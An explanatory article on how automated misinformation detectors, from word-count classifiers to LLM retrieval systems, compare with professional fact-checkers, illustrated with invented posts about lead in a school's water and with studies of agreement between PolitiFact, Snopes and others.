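# Automated misinformation indicators and expert fact-checking: who decides what is false, and how training data shapes the verdict

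## What is the difference between a misinformation indicator and a fact-check?

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Professional fact-checkers identify it by taking a claim, looking for evidence about it and publishing a rating with their reasons. Software can work much faster by measuring indicators, which are features of a text or its source, such as emotional tone or the past record of the website that published it, and flagging whatever resembles earlier misinformation. A fact-check assesses whether the claim itself is true, so it can contradict what the indicators suggest.

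Researchers have not settled on one definition of misinformation. The National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025), a report by a US scientific committee, cites a review of health research that found 75 definitions of misinformation and related terms. Many writers reserve the word "disinformation" for falsehoods that the person sharing them knows to be untrue. The committee left intent out of its definition because intent depends on who is sharing a claim and is hard to establish once the claim has passed through a network of people. Under its definition, which covers only science, a claim is misinformation if it conflicts with the weight of accepted evidence "at the time". Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the accepted view was that the virus spread through surfaces, but within months the evidence had shifted towards airborne spread. If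 a post about surfaces from the first weeks were reposted a year later, software that measures only wording would give it the same score, even though the evidence had changed.

### From indicators to verdicts

Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, reviewed 175 papers. They describe an indicator (they prefer the word "signal") as a small unit of information used as evidence in assessing how credible something is. Some indicators come from the text alone, such as insults or emotional appeals. Others require outside information, such as the account's history, the web domain's reputation or the number of shares. Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues (2018), in *A Structured Response to Misinformation*, had earlier made the same distinction for news articles, between content signals and context signals. Neither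 kind establishes that a claim is false. Srba and colleagues point out that content can lack credibility without being untrue, and an anonymous account with no history may well be right.

A detector is software that turns either indicators or evidence from outside documents into a score or a true/false output. A verdict is a statement, by anyone or anything, that a claim is true, false or something in between. A detector's "false" and a fact-checker's "false" are both verdicts. They can look identical on a screen but may rest on very different grounds.

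*A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) defines fact-checking as assessing whether claims in writing or speech are true, and gives an example from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation. In a presidential debate in September 2020, Donald Trump said that he had brought back 700,000 manufacturing jobs and that Barack Obama and Joe Biden had "brought back nothing". PolitiFact compared this with job figures showing that manufacturing had gained about 450,000 jobs under Trump before the pandemic, and 916,000 under Obama and Biden, counting from the recovery after the Great Recession. It rated the claim False. A reader could object to parts of this, such as the choice of starting point, but the objection would be about employment statistics, which can't be obtained by analysing Trump's phrasing.

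### Two invented posts

The difference matters most when style and truth point in opposite directions. Here are two invented posts about an invented school.

> **The sensational post:** "OUTRAGEOUS!!! They KNEW there was LEAD in our kids' water at Millbrook Primary and told us NOTHING for five months!!! Share this NOW!!!"

> **The sober post:** "The county laboratory found no detectable lead in water samples taken at Millbrook Primary School in March."

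Suppose the laboratory's report on the March samples records lead at four times the legal limit, and the school received the report that month but did not write to parents until August. Then the sensational post is true and the sober one is false.

A detector that measures wording would probably flag the sensational post for its capitals, exclamation marks, anger, unnamed "they" and demand to share. It would probably pass the sober post, which names an institution, gives a month and contains no emotional words, as careful news reports tend to do. Both outputs would be wrong. A fact-checker might start with the same suspicions, but would then have to check each claim by asking for the laboratory report and the school's letter to parents, which settle whether the posts are true.

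Experiments on real articles support this caution about wording. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (2017), Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked claim by claim. Their software used writing style to separate extremely one-sided outlets from mainstream ones with 75% accuracy, but it was very poor at identifying false articles. Among articles from the one-sided outlets, 42% of those it flagged as false were false or partly false, compared with 39% of all the articles in that test, so picking at random would have done almost as well.

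Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Truth over Tricks* that positive or negative emotion in a text does not make its content true or false. Their example of misinformation that only factual knowledge can catch is "The capital of Greece is Thessaloniki", a sentence with nothing suspicious in its style. Falsehoods in a sober style have also become easy to produce. People write differently when they are trying to deceive, but Schuster, Shah and colleagues found in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (2019) that the language models of that time produced text in a consistent style whatever the motive behind it.

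Large language models (LLMs) complicate this distinction somewhat, because they learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions about a claim. An LLM's training will have covered the capital of Greece but not one school's water in March, so without outside documents its output on the Millbrook posts can rest on little more than how plausible they look. In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (May 2026), Lai gave four models the text of true articles and nothing else. DeepSeek-V3.2 classed 17.5% of the entertainment stories as fake, compared with 7.4% of the hard news, and GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash rarely misclassified either kind. Rewriting a sample of 50 entertainment stories in a drier style brought no consistent improvement, so tone was probably not the main reason they were classed as fake.

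### Counting a detector's mistakes

Many detectors learn from examples that somebody has marked "true" or "false". These marks are called training labels, and the labels that developers treat as correct are the ground truth. Aïmeur, Brassard and Sallami, in *Too Focused on Accuracy to Notice the Fallout*, contrast labelling misleading content, where experts can disagree, with sorting photographs of cats and dogs, where most people agree on the answer. Developers usually test a detector by comparing its outputs with the ground truth on examples kept out of training. A high test score therefore means that the detector agrees closely with the labels, so the score is only as reliable as the labels are.

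Where a detector produces a score, somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a post. Take 100 invented posts, 20 of them false, and a detector that flags 25 at its current threshold:

| | Flagged as false | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that are false | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Posts that are true | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The ten true posts that the detector flagged are false positives, and the sensational post about Millbrook would be among them. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are false, is 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall, the share of false posts that the detector flagged, is 15 of 20, or 75%. The sober post would be one of the five it missed. The detector classifies 85 of the 100 posts correctly, but software that never flagged anything would classify 80 correctly.

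Raising the threshold usually increases precision but lowers recall. At a stricter setting, the same detector might flag only ten posts, nine of them false. Precision would rise to 90%, and recall would fall to 45%.

Precision also depends on the base rate, meaning the share of posts in the collection that are actually false. In the table it is 20%. Suppose that a platform runs the detector, at the original threshold, on 1,000 posts of which only 40 are false, and that it errs as often as before on each kind of post. It flags 30 of the 40 false posts and 120 of the 960 true ones. Precision drops from 60% to 20%, although nobody has touched the software. (This is also why the 42% that Potthast and colleagues measured was such a weak result: the base rate in their test was 39%.)

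### Three decisions that often get run together

The question of who decides what is false covers three decisions: what to check, what the verdict is, and what follows from the verdict. A different person or piece of software can make each one.

Fact-checkers have been most willing to share the job of choosing what to check with machines. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* (2025) describes how this works at one British organisation. Its tools monitor newspapers, broadcasts, online video, social media and parliamentary records, about a third of a million sentences on a typical weekday, and score claims by how likely they are to be worth a fact-checker's time. In one case the software picked out coverage that misreported a study of prostate cancer screening. A fact-checker contacted the study's author, who corrected the report and approached a newspaper, which also issued a correction.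 The software's score estimated only whether the coverage was worth checking, and plenty of claims that are worth checking turn out to be true. Statements that nobody could check drop out at this stage. Guo and colleagues give the example "I woke up at 7 am today", for which no one could gather suitable evidence. "Share this NOW" in the Millbrook post also drops out, because it is an instruction.

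*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) gives the usual order of a fact-check as choosing a claim, searching for evidence, assigning a verdict and writing up the result. Many claims do not fit a true/false output. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) gives the examples of claims that are partially correct and claims that are correct but misleading without extra context. The sensational post would be of the second kind if the school had known for five months but had switched the pupils to bottled water on the first day. Every statement in the post would still be accurate, but a fact-checker would want readers to know about the bottled water.

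A verdict of "false" does not determine what happens to a post. A platform can put a warning label beside it, show it to fewer people, delete it or leave it alone, and readers can still believe or share it. Researchers have often left these decisions out. Schlichtkrull, Ousidhoum and Vlachos (2023), in *The Intended Uses of Automated Fact-Checking Artefacts*, analysed 100 highly cited papers on automated fact-checking and related tasks, and found that 31% proposed to identify potential misinformation without discussing what would happen to it after flagging.

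That gap is serious because the harm from a mistake depends on the final decision. A false positive takes up some of a fact-checker's working day if the flag only sends the sensational post for review, but it deprives parents of a true warning about lead if the flag deletes the post. A threshold low enough to be useful for finding claims to check would be reckless for removing posts, so precision and recall figures mean little until somebody specifies what the flags are for. A platform that automatically deletes everything above a threshold is using one number to make all three decisions.

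### Why people want automation, and why others resist it

The case for automation is based on volume and speed. A single check can take professionals several hours or days, according to Guo and colleagues, and there are few professionals. Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*, counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on June 1, 2026 for the Duke Reporters' Lab, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) covers 141 signatories to the network's code of principles, 61.7% of which had ten or fewer full-time employees.

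The objections concern both errors and who is responsible for them. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* warns that publishing incorrect fact-checks could seriously damage an organisation's reputation, on which its influence depends. Aïmeur and colleagues add that flagging legitimate news as fake can suppress minority or dissenting views, and that it remains unclear how to meet the obligations owed to affected publishers and readers. In February 2025, Full Fact's AI team wrote that they never ask a model whether a claim is true, because no model could answer reliably. That judgement predates the models of late 2026. Even so, in the network's February 2026 survey, 5.8% of organisations expected AI to take the lead in their work over the next three years, down from 12.9% in the previous report, while 73% expected it to play a supporting role.

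## How does software decide that a text looks false?

A detector can use text features its developers chose, patterns a language model learned from labelled examples, facts an LLM learned in training, or documents it finds by searching.

### Counting features of the text

In the oldest method, developers pick features that they expect to differ between true and false texts, such as length, readability, positive or negative words (sentiment), pronouns, and words with a moral charge like "betray" or "shame". Software counts these with simple rules and word lists, and a formula called a classifier turns the counts into a category.

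Logistic regression is one of the simplest classifiers. It multiplies each count by a weight, adds everything up and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Here is a detector with three features and invented weights:

> total = −0.5 + 0.6 × (words in capitals) + 0.4 × (pronouns) − 0.1 × (words in the post)
>
> score = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)), where e is about 2.718

A total of zero gives a score of 0.5. Positive totals push the score towards 1 ("false") and negative totals push it towards 0 ("true"). The sensational post about Millbrook has five words in capitals, three pronouns ("they", "our" and "us") and 23 words, so its total is −0.5 + 3.0 + 1.2 − 2.3 = 1.4, which gives a score of 0.80. The table adds the sober post and a calmer version of the sensational one: "They knew there was lead in our kids' water at Millbrook Primary and told us nothing for five months."

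| Post | Capitals | Pronouns | Words | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensational post (true) | 5 | 3 | 23 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| Calmer version (true) | 0 | 3 | 19 | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| Sober post (false) | 0 | 0 | 17 | −2.2 | 0.10 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags only the sensational post. At 0.2 it also flags the calmer version, and at 0.9 it flags none of the three. The sober post is the only false one, but it has the lowest score, so any threshold low enough to flag it also flags both true posts. The calmer version contains the same allegation as the sensational post but scores 0.23 instead of 0.80, mostly because it lacks the capitals.

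In a real detector, the weights come from training. The software scores labelled examples, then adjusts the weights so that examples labelled "false" score closer to 1 and those labelled "true" score closer to 0. Capitals get a positive weight if they helped to separate the two groups. One advantage of this method is that anybody can look up the weights and see why a post scored 0.80.

### Combining many small signals

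Most systems follow the same routine, according to a survey by Srba and colleagues: they choose a set of "credibility signals", detect each one, then combine them. The survey's authors also report that a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, has collected more than 200 such signals. In an early example from the survey, Weerkamp and De Rijke scored blog posts on 11 features, such as capitals, spelling and length, and combined these with simple weights. El Ballouli and colleagues later used 48 signals on Arabic tweets and fed them to a random forest, a classifier that pools the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of tests on the signals. Designers also have to keep track of whether a signal counts in a text's favour, as quoting an expert does, or against it, as insults do.

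LLMs can detect signals that simple rules could not count. In *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (2023), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues asked LLaMa2-Platypus-70B, an open model from that year, nineteen separate questions about each news article. One question was whether the article made claims about correlation and causation; others covered missing evidence, clickbait titles and spelling. The model could answer yes, no or unsure, and every "yes" counted against the article.

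A majority vote over the nineteen answers would give a spelling mistake as much weight as a complete lack of evidence. It would also count the same thing twice when two signals nearly always appear together, as sensationalism and emotional language might. Leite and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that estimates a weight for each signal, without any training labels, from how the answers agree and overlap across many articles.

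The researchers measured the result with the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. The detector in the previous section, with a precision of 60% and a recall of 75%, has an F1 of 0.67 for false posts. Researchers can also calculate an F1 for true items, and the average of the two is called macro F1. Both F1 scores matter because software that called everything true would get a respectable F1 for true items but zero for false ones.

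Across four collections of political and celebrity news, the nineteen signals gave an average macro F1 of 0.78. On average, the system wrongly flagged 10.8% of the true articles and missed 32.8% of the false ones. The false articles it caught had triggered an average of 7.6 signals each, compared with 0.9 for those it missed. Like the sober post about Millbrook, the missed articles had hardly anything on the surface to object to, so a twentieth question about the text would probably not have helped much.

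### Learning from labelled examples

Developers can also let a language model find the features. RoBERTa, which researchers at Facebook released in 2019, first learned to predict missing words in a huge amount of ordinary text. To turn it into a detector, developers add a final layer that outputs "true" or "false" and then fine-tune the model, which means running labelled articles through it and adjusting its internal weights whenever the output differs from the label. The detector has over a hundred million weights, and none of them represents anything as simple as the use of capital letters, so nobody can read off the reason for a score.

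Fine-tuning works very well when the test texts come from the same collection as the training texts. Leite and colleagues trained RoBERTa on part of each collection and tested it on the rest, where it reached an average macro F1 of 0.89, well above the nineteen signals. When they tested each trained model on the three other collections, the average fell to 0.46, about what tossing a coin would score, while the signals still scored 0.75.

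In the most extreme case, RoBERTa scored 0.97 on a collection in which paid online workers had written the false versions of political stories, but 0.21 when the researchers moved it to celebrity gossip. It had presumably learned shortcuts, which are features that correlate with falsehood in one collection but don't make a story false. A developer who tested it only on the first collection would have missed the problem.

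### Asking an LLM from memory

A user can paste a text into an LLM and ask whether it is true, without supplying any labelled examples. Leite and colleagues also tried this, asking LLaMa2-Platypus-70B only whether each of the same articles contained misinformation. Macro F1 was 0.57, compared with 0.78 when they asked the same model nineteen narrower questions. The model is weak by the standards of late 2026, so the 0.57 itself is of little interest now. The gap is more informative because it came entirely from how the researchers used the model.

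Such a verdict could rest on how plausible the wording is or on what the model retains about the subject. In October 2026, Lu and Setiawan tried to separate the two in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model. They gave it 2,554 fact-checked claims without evidence, then the same claims with placeholders instead of names, places and dates. The share of true claims it classed as true fell from 42% to 13%. For the claim that Russia had developed a new vaccine against COVID-19, the probability it assigned to "true" fell from 1.00 to 0.00.

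Removing names makes any claim harder to check, so some drop was to be expected. As a control, Lu and Setiawan ran the same test on GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before almost all of the claims were made. GPT-2-XL instead classed more true claims as true once the names were removed. It classified claims poorly even with the names included, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that Qwen3-14B had mostly been relying on memorized outcomes of well-known stories.

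Hiding the names barely changed overall accuracy, which fell from 71% to 68%. About two thirds of the claims were false, so the model could get 68% right by answering "false" to nearly everything, as it did when the names were hidden. Larger models will recognise many more claims than Qwen3-14B did, but they still cannot recall events that took place after their training ended, and much misinformation is about new events.

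### Adding a search

Retrieval gives the software something to go on besides the text and its own training. The idea is older than today's LLMs: Botnevik, Sakariassen and Setty (2020), in *BRENDA*, took the top ten Google results for a claim and had a neural network classify the claim against them. FakeCheckRAG, which Sallami and Aïmeur (2026) built as the engine of a browser extension called Aletheia, follows a similar plan with GPT-4 doing most of the work. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for giving an LLM outside documents before it answers.) It goes through these steps:

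1. GPT-4 reduces the submitted text to a single key claim and writes a search query for it.
2. The software sends the query to Google and collects the top ten results.
3. It drops any result from a list of 1,044 sites known for fake news.
4. GPT-4 marks each remaining result as supporting the claim, refuting it or unrelated to it, and adds a short rationale.
5. Another call to GPT-4 combines these marks into a verdict of "real", "fake" or "not enough information", with a confidence between 0 and 100.
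6. If the verdict is "not enough information" or the confidence is under 50, the software writes a new query and searches again, for up to three rounds in total.

The process takes 8 to 17 seconds. For the sober post about Millbrook, the verdict would depend on what was online. If the county had published the laboratory's report, GPT-4 could mark it as refuting the claim. If the only relevant page were a school newsletter assuring parents that the water was clean, GPT-4 might well mark that as support and return "real". A fact-checker in the same position could phone the laboratory. The sensational post alleges both that there was lead in the water and that the school kept quiet about it, so step 1 would drop one of these claims before any search began.

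Sallami and Aïmeur tested the system on 744 news items from the PolitiFact collection, named after the organisation whose ratings supplied its training labels. With GPT-4, the system scored an F1 of 0.85 for real items and 0.83 for fake ones. Limiting it to a single search lowered these scores to 0.80 and 0.79. With no retrieval, they fell to 0.57 and 0.55, when a coin toss would get about 0.5 on each. Nearly all of the useful information therefore came from the retrieved documents, and very little came from an item's wording or what the model could recall about it.

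There is a complication with the no-retrieval figures. In an earlier paper, Sallami and Aïmeur (2025), in *Aletheia*, gave exactly the same numbers for GPT-3.5-turbo working alone, which is an older and weaker model. The comparison may therefore mix the benefit of searching with the benefit of a better model. Fortunately they also tested GPT-3.5-turbo with retrieval, and it scored 0.82 and 0.74, so searching accounts for most of the improvement either way. (That version still missed 41% of the fake items, which the 0.82 for real items does nothing to reveal.)

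On LIAR, a larger collection of short statements, the reported F1 scores are 0.87 for real items and 0.83 for fake ones. The 0.83 is lower than both the precision (0.84) and the recall (0.87) printed beside it, which is impossible for an F1 score. The large gaps in these results are probably sound, but differences of a few hundredths shouldn't be relied on.

### Evidence, or somebody else's verdict?

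More seriously, the PolitiFact collection contains only items that fact-checkers had already assessed, so a search for a claim may well return their article with the rating at the top. The list of 1,044 sites covers only unreliable sources, and Sallami and Aïmeur describe no step that removes fact-checkers' pages. Part of the 0.85 therefore probably reflects how well Google finds published verdicts. Fact-checks can easily end up among the evidence. When Botnevik and colleagues demonstrated BRENDA on the claim that swallowing disinfectant cures Covid-19, one of the three pieces of evidence displayed was a CNN article headed "Fact check".

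For somebody using the extension, an existing fact-check is about the most useful thing a search could find. But the score comes from a test full of claims that fact-checkers had already checked, so it is a poor guide to performance on the many claims they hadn't.

Other researchers have tried to keep published verdicts out of the evidence. *VeraCT Scan* (2024), a similar system, filtered fact-checking content out of its search results. In *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (2025), Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues excluded well-known US fact-checking sites and any search snippet containing words such as "PolitiFact" or "debunk". All four Llama 3 models they tested on 17,856 PolitiFact claims still did better with evidence than without it, and the larger models improved the most. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) kept the fact-checkers'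 articles but used GPT-4o-mini to delete every sentence that stated or strongly implied the verdict.

Even an ordinary news report can reveal whether a claim is true if it was published after the claim. Lu and Setiawan removed fact-checking sites from their evidence and dated the remaining pages. On 2,513 claims, Qwen3-14B was right 75.3% of the time with no evidence, 78.2% with pages that already existed when the claim was made, and 84.4% with all the remaining pages. For more than half of the claims, they found no page that definitely predated the claim, so some of the rise from 78.2% to 84.4% reflects missing early evidence. Among claims that did have early evidence, adding the later pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Their model and claims differ from those of Sallami and Aïmeur, but retrieval does seem to help a detector considerably less when the claim is new.

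Software can also misjudge a claim after finding the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested another small model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters, in November 2026. They first made searching almost trivial by giving the model tiny collections that contained only the relevant evidence. A single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had evidence, yet accuracy on the three sets of claims was only between 65% and 81%. Searching repeatedly took two to nine times as many calls to the model and did not consistently improve accuracy. With full collections, including all of Wikipedia, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and searching repeatedly did not make up the loss.

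That is at odds with FakeCheckRAG, where three rounds of searching raised F1 from about 0.78 to 0.85 on the PolitiFact items. It's hard to say why, because the two systems differ in so many ways. One uses GPT-4 and the live web, while the other uses a much smaller model and fixed archives. One possible reason is that an extra round on the live web gives the system another chance to find a published fact-check.

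Pavlíček and colleagues traced one error in which the model had the evidence it needed but the final verdict was still wrong. The claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country. The search found a sentence stating that the holiday does honour them. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the claim was refuted, but it entered "supported" in the verdict field of the same reply. A safety rule, which accepts "supported" only if at least one passage supports the claim, then changed the verdict to "not enough information". That verdict is usually meant for cases where evidence is lacking, but in this study 34 claims that were definitely true or false received it after a single search, and the model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them.

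### What a confidence score means

Many detectors attach a confidence score to their verdicts, and a reader who sees "fake, 90%" will probably assume that nine out of ten such verdicts are correct. That is true only if the score is calibrated. Checking calibration requires collecting many verdicts given with 90% confidence and seeing whether about 90% of them match the ground truth. F1 does not measure calibration because its calculation leaves out the confidence scores.

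Systems also produce the number in different ways. In the logistic example, 0.80 came from adding up weighted counts. Qwen3-14B's 1.00 for the Russian vaccine was the probability that the next word of its reply would be "True" and not "False". FakeCheckRAG prompts GPT-4 to write a percentage in its reply.

None of these measures how much evidence there is. With the names hidden, the vaccine claim was only that an unnamed place had developed a vaccine against an unnamed thing. Nobody could check that, so the sensible response was to abstain or give a probability somewhere in the middle, but Qwen3-14B put the probability of "true" at 0.00. A high score doesn't guarantee a stable verdict either. Pavlíček and colleagues sent the same 293 requests to their model twice, with settings meant to remove randomness, and 20 verdicts changed.

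A lower base rate of false items reduces precision and also makes scores poorly calibrated. A score calibrated on a collection where half the items are false will be far too high on a platform where few posts are false, unless someone adjusts it.

FakeCheckRAG also uses the confidence score to determine whether to continue searching. Once GPT-4 returns "real" or "fake" with a confidence of 50 or more, the software stops. This saves time on easy claims, but the software never searches again after a confident mistake. If the school newsletter led GPT-4 to return "real" with a confidence of 85 for the sober post, the software would stop, even if a different query would have found the laboratory's report.

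The explanation that accompanies the verdict does not guard against this. Sallami and Aïmeur describe the explanations as evidence-based, but the prompt they print for this step gives GPT-4 only the claim, the verdict and the confidence score, and none of the search results. GPT-4 therefore has to justify a verdict that is already fixed, and it could justify a wrong one just as fluently. The short rationales from step 4 would better show why the system called something fake, because GPT-4 is given a search result when it writes each one.

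## How do fact-checkers reach a verdict, and how often do they agree?

A fact-checker's rating is a judgement about the evidence, and editors usually review it before publication. When two organisations check the same claim, they give it the same rating about two-thirds of the time. Most disagreements are small, and outright contradictions are very rare.

### One claim, step by step

In early 2019, Facebook posts said that Ben Carson, then the US housing secretary, wanted illegal immigrants who were caught voting to be stripped of citizenship. PolitiFact rated the claim Mostly False, while Snopes, another US fact-checking site, rated it Mostly True. *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) found no other real contradiction among 749 claims that both sites had checked. Although the disagreement was unusual, the sites reached their ratings through the normal steps.

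PolitiFact first decides whether a claim is worth checking. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) lists its five tests: whether the claim contains a verifiable fact, seems misleading, is significant, is likely to be repeated, and would make a typical person wonder if it is true. A quotation circulating about a cabinet member easily passes these tests.

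The fact-checker then tries to contact whoever made the claim and ask for evidence. This often fails with posts from strangers online, but the check continues without a reply.

The best evidence for checking a claim about what somebody said is the original words. Carson wrote in a 2014 column that "Anyone caught involved in voter fraud" should be deported and lose citizenship. Snopes took "anyone" to mean illegal immigrants, while PolitiFact argued that it could include any American. People in the country illegally have no US citizenship to lose, which favours PolitiFact's reading, but governments normally deport foreigners, which favours Snopes's. Fact-checkers also consult experts, but an immigration lawyer could explain who can lose citizenship and still be unable to determine whom Carson meant.

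Fact-checkers then rate the statement. PolitiFact's scale has six levels: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False and Pants on Fire. Half True is for a partly accurate statement that leaves out something important, and Mostly False is for one that has a little truth but ignores critical facts. False means the statement is inaccurate, and Pants on Fire means it is both inaccurate and ridiculous.

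A PolitiFact reporter recommends a rating, but a panel of three editors, known as the "tribunal", decides each one, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, which was PolitiFact's partner in Georgia. The editors can ask questions or send the story back for more research before voting to accept the recommendation or choose another rating.

A published verdict is not always final, because new evidence can appear. On April 9, 2021, Snopes gave an Unproven rating to the claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. PolitiFact rated the same claim False three days later.

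The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) sets rules for much of this procedure in *The commitments of the Code of Principles*. Organisations that sign the code commit to non-partisanship, openness about their sources, funding and methods, and open and honest corrections. Independent assessors test each applicant against 31 criteria. For example, signatories must check every key element of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one relevant source exists, and must set out the evidence on both sides. They must also publish an explanation of how they choose claims. The code contains no rating scale, so two organisations can follow it and still rate a claim differently.

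The last step, from evidence to rating, is the hardest to describe. Several of the fact-checkers Warren and colleagues interviewed struggled to explain exactly how they decide. Some cited gut feeling or instinct, although they pointed to the evidence when pressed. Some organisations, including Full Fact and Italy's Pagella Politica, avoid fixed ratings and instead publish a verdict of one or more sentences. This lets them specify which part of a claim is wrong, but readers can't take in the verdict at a glance.

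### How often organisations agree

*Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) compared PolitiFact with the Fact Checker column of *The Washington Post*, which gave false or misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Lim collected 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 from the *Post*, all of statements by candidates in the 2016 US presidential race, but only 77 statements appeared in both sets. Lee and colleagues used software to match 11,639 Snopes checks with 10,710 from PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. In Brazil, Lelo compared 600 checks that five organisations published during the 2022 presidential election. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results of Lelo's study.

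| Study | Organisations | Claims checked by more than one | Same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lim | PolitiFact and *The Washington Post* | 77 | 49 (64%) |
| Lee and colleagues | Snopes and PolitiFact | 749 | 521 (70%) |
| Lelo | Five in Brazil | 142 | 97 (68%) |

These figures are similar even though the countries, topics and methods differ greatly. In most of the remaining third of cases, the fact-checkers' ratings were close but not identical. According to an encyclopaedia article, *Fact checking*, another 22 statements in Lim's sample received close ratings, which brings the share with identical or close ratings to 92%.

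Lee and colleagues read all 228 of their mismatches to find the causes. In 98 cases, Snopes had used a category that PolitiFact lacks, such as Miscaptioned or Satire. In 57, the software had paired claims that differed in a crucial detail, such as whether five people or only one died during the Capitol riot. Another 13 resulted from timing, as with DMX, and 59 from a difference in focus. None of these causes explained the one remaining mismatch, the Carson claim.

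They conclude that agreement is very high, which is fair for the first two groups but overstates agreement on the 59. One of the 59 was a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay raise. Snopes and PolitiFact both found that salaries had not changed since 2009. Snopes rated the claim False, but PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. The two sites agreed on the facts but made different judgements about how much the budgets should count in the claim's favour, and ratings include judgements of this kind.

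The organisations did not always work independently either. PolitiFact's article on DMX cited Snopes's, and a fact-checker who has read another's work is more likely to reach the same verdict. Agreement tends to be lower when people rate claims separately. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that when Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts from X, the fact-checkers agreed 59.3% of the time.

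Percentages like these also include some agreement by luck. About 11% of PolitiFact's articles and 29% of Snopes's rate a claim True or Mostly True. If both sites assigned ratings at random in those proportions, they would still agree 67% of the time on whether a claim belonged in that group. Researchers can correct for luck with a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had experts judge whether claims were true, and their alpha was only 0.39. One claim that divided them was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, which leaves unclear how many states have to say so and how openly.

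Giving experts the same evidence does not necessarily make them agree. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), five medical experts assessed the same five claims using the same research abstracts. Their agreement stayed low even after the researchers had revised the task several times with the experts' help. Five claims are far too few to estimate how often experts agree in general.

### Why the middle of the scale is harder

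Lim found that fact-checkers agreed most at the ends of the scale, as did Markowitz and colleagues, who compared PolitiFact's ratings of Donald Trump's statements as president with the *Washington Post*'s. Nearly everything PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire also received a high number of Pinocchios from the *Post*. Among statements PolitiFact rated Half True, the number of Pinocchios looked almost random.

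One reason fact-checkers disagree about claims in the middle of the rating scale is that they have to weigh the true parts of a claim against the false or missing ones. Trump said that he had won awards for environmental protection. He had received a personal award for donating land in New York State after a plan for a golf course there failed. PolitiFact rated the claim Half True, but the *Washington Post* gave it four Pinocchios, its rating for "whoppers". More research into the award would not settle which rating was right.

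The Millbrook posts differ in the same way. Any fact-checker with the laboratory report would rate the sober post False. The sensational post would be harder to rate if the school had given pupils bottled water from the first day. One fact-checker might rate it Mostly True, while another might choose Half True because parents would believe their children had drunk the lead.

Politicians also make claims in the middle of the scale harder to rate by choosing ambiguous words, as Lim points out. A fact-checker then has to decide what the claim means before rating it, as with Carson's "anyone". The middle ratings also leave more room for disagreement because a small difference in strictness can move a Half True up or down, but a True only down.

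Finally, the scales themselves don't line up. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, told Poynter (2017) that two Pinocchios could be equivalent to either Half True or Mostly False. She was responding to an early draft of Lim's study, which reported that 14 of 70 statements had received completely opposite ratings. Poynter went through the tables and found no claim that one organisation had put at the top of the scale and the other in either of the bottom two places. Lim had divided each scale in half, so that Half True counted as true and Mostly False as false, and neighbouring ratings became opposites. (Poynter, a journalism institute, is not a neutral party: it hosts the IFCN and now owns PolitiFact. But anybody can check the arithmetic.)

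### The charge of political bias

The most persistent complaint about fact-checkers is that they choose claims unfairly. An organisation could rate every claim correctly and still make one party look dishonest by checking more of that party's dubious statements. Fact-checkers have wide discretion because public figures make far more checkable statements than anybody could check. The *Post* tried to record every false or misleading claim Trump made during his presidency, and listed 30,573. Its list still omitted 22.6% of the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse.

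In 2025, Altuncu and colleagues ran a language model called politicalBiasBERT on articles from 39 organisations. It classed more of the organisations as leaning left than right, although a considerable number leaned right. This is weak evidence, because the model scores the political slant of a text, and the slant of a long quotation from a politician could affect an article's score. Altuncu and colleagues also call the scores "not decisive".

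In reply, fact-checkers point to their published rules. The IFCN's code forbids signatories to concentrate unduly on one side and requires them to choose claims mainly for their reach and importance. A fair process should produce more False ratings for a politician who makes more false statements, so equal numbers of False ratings would not prove fairness.

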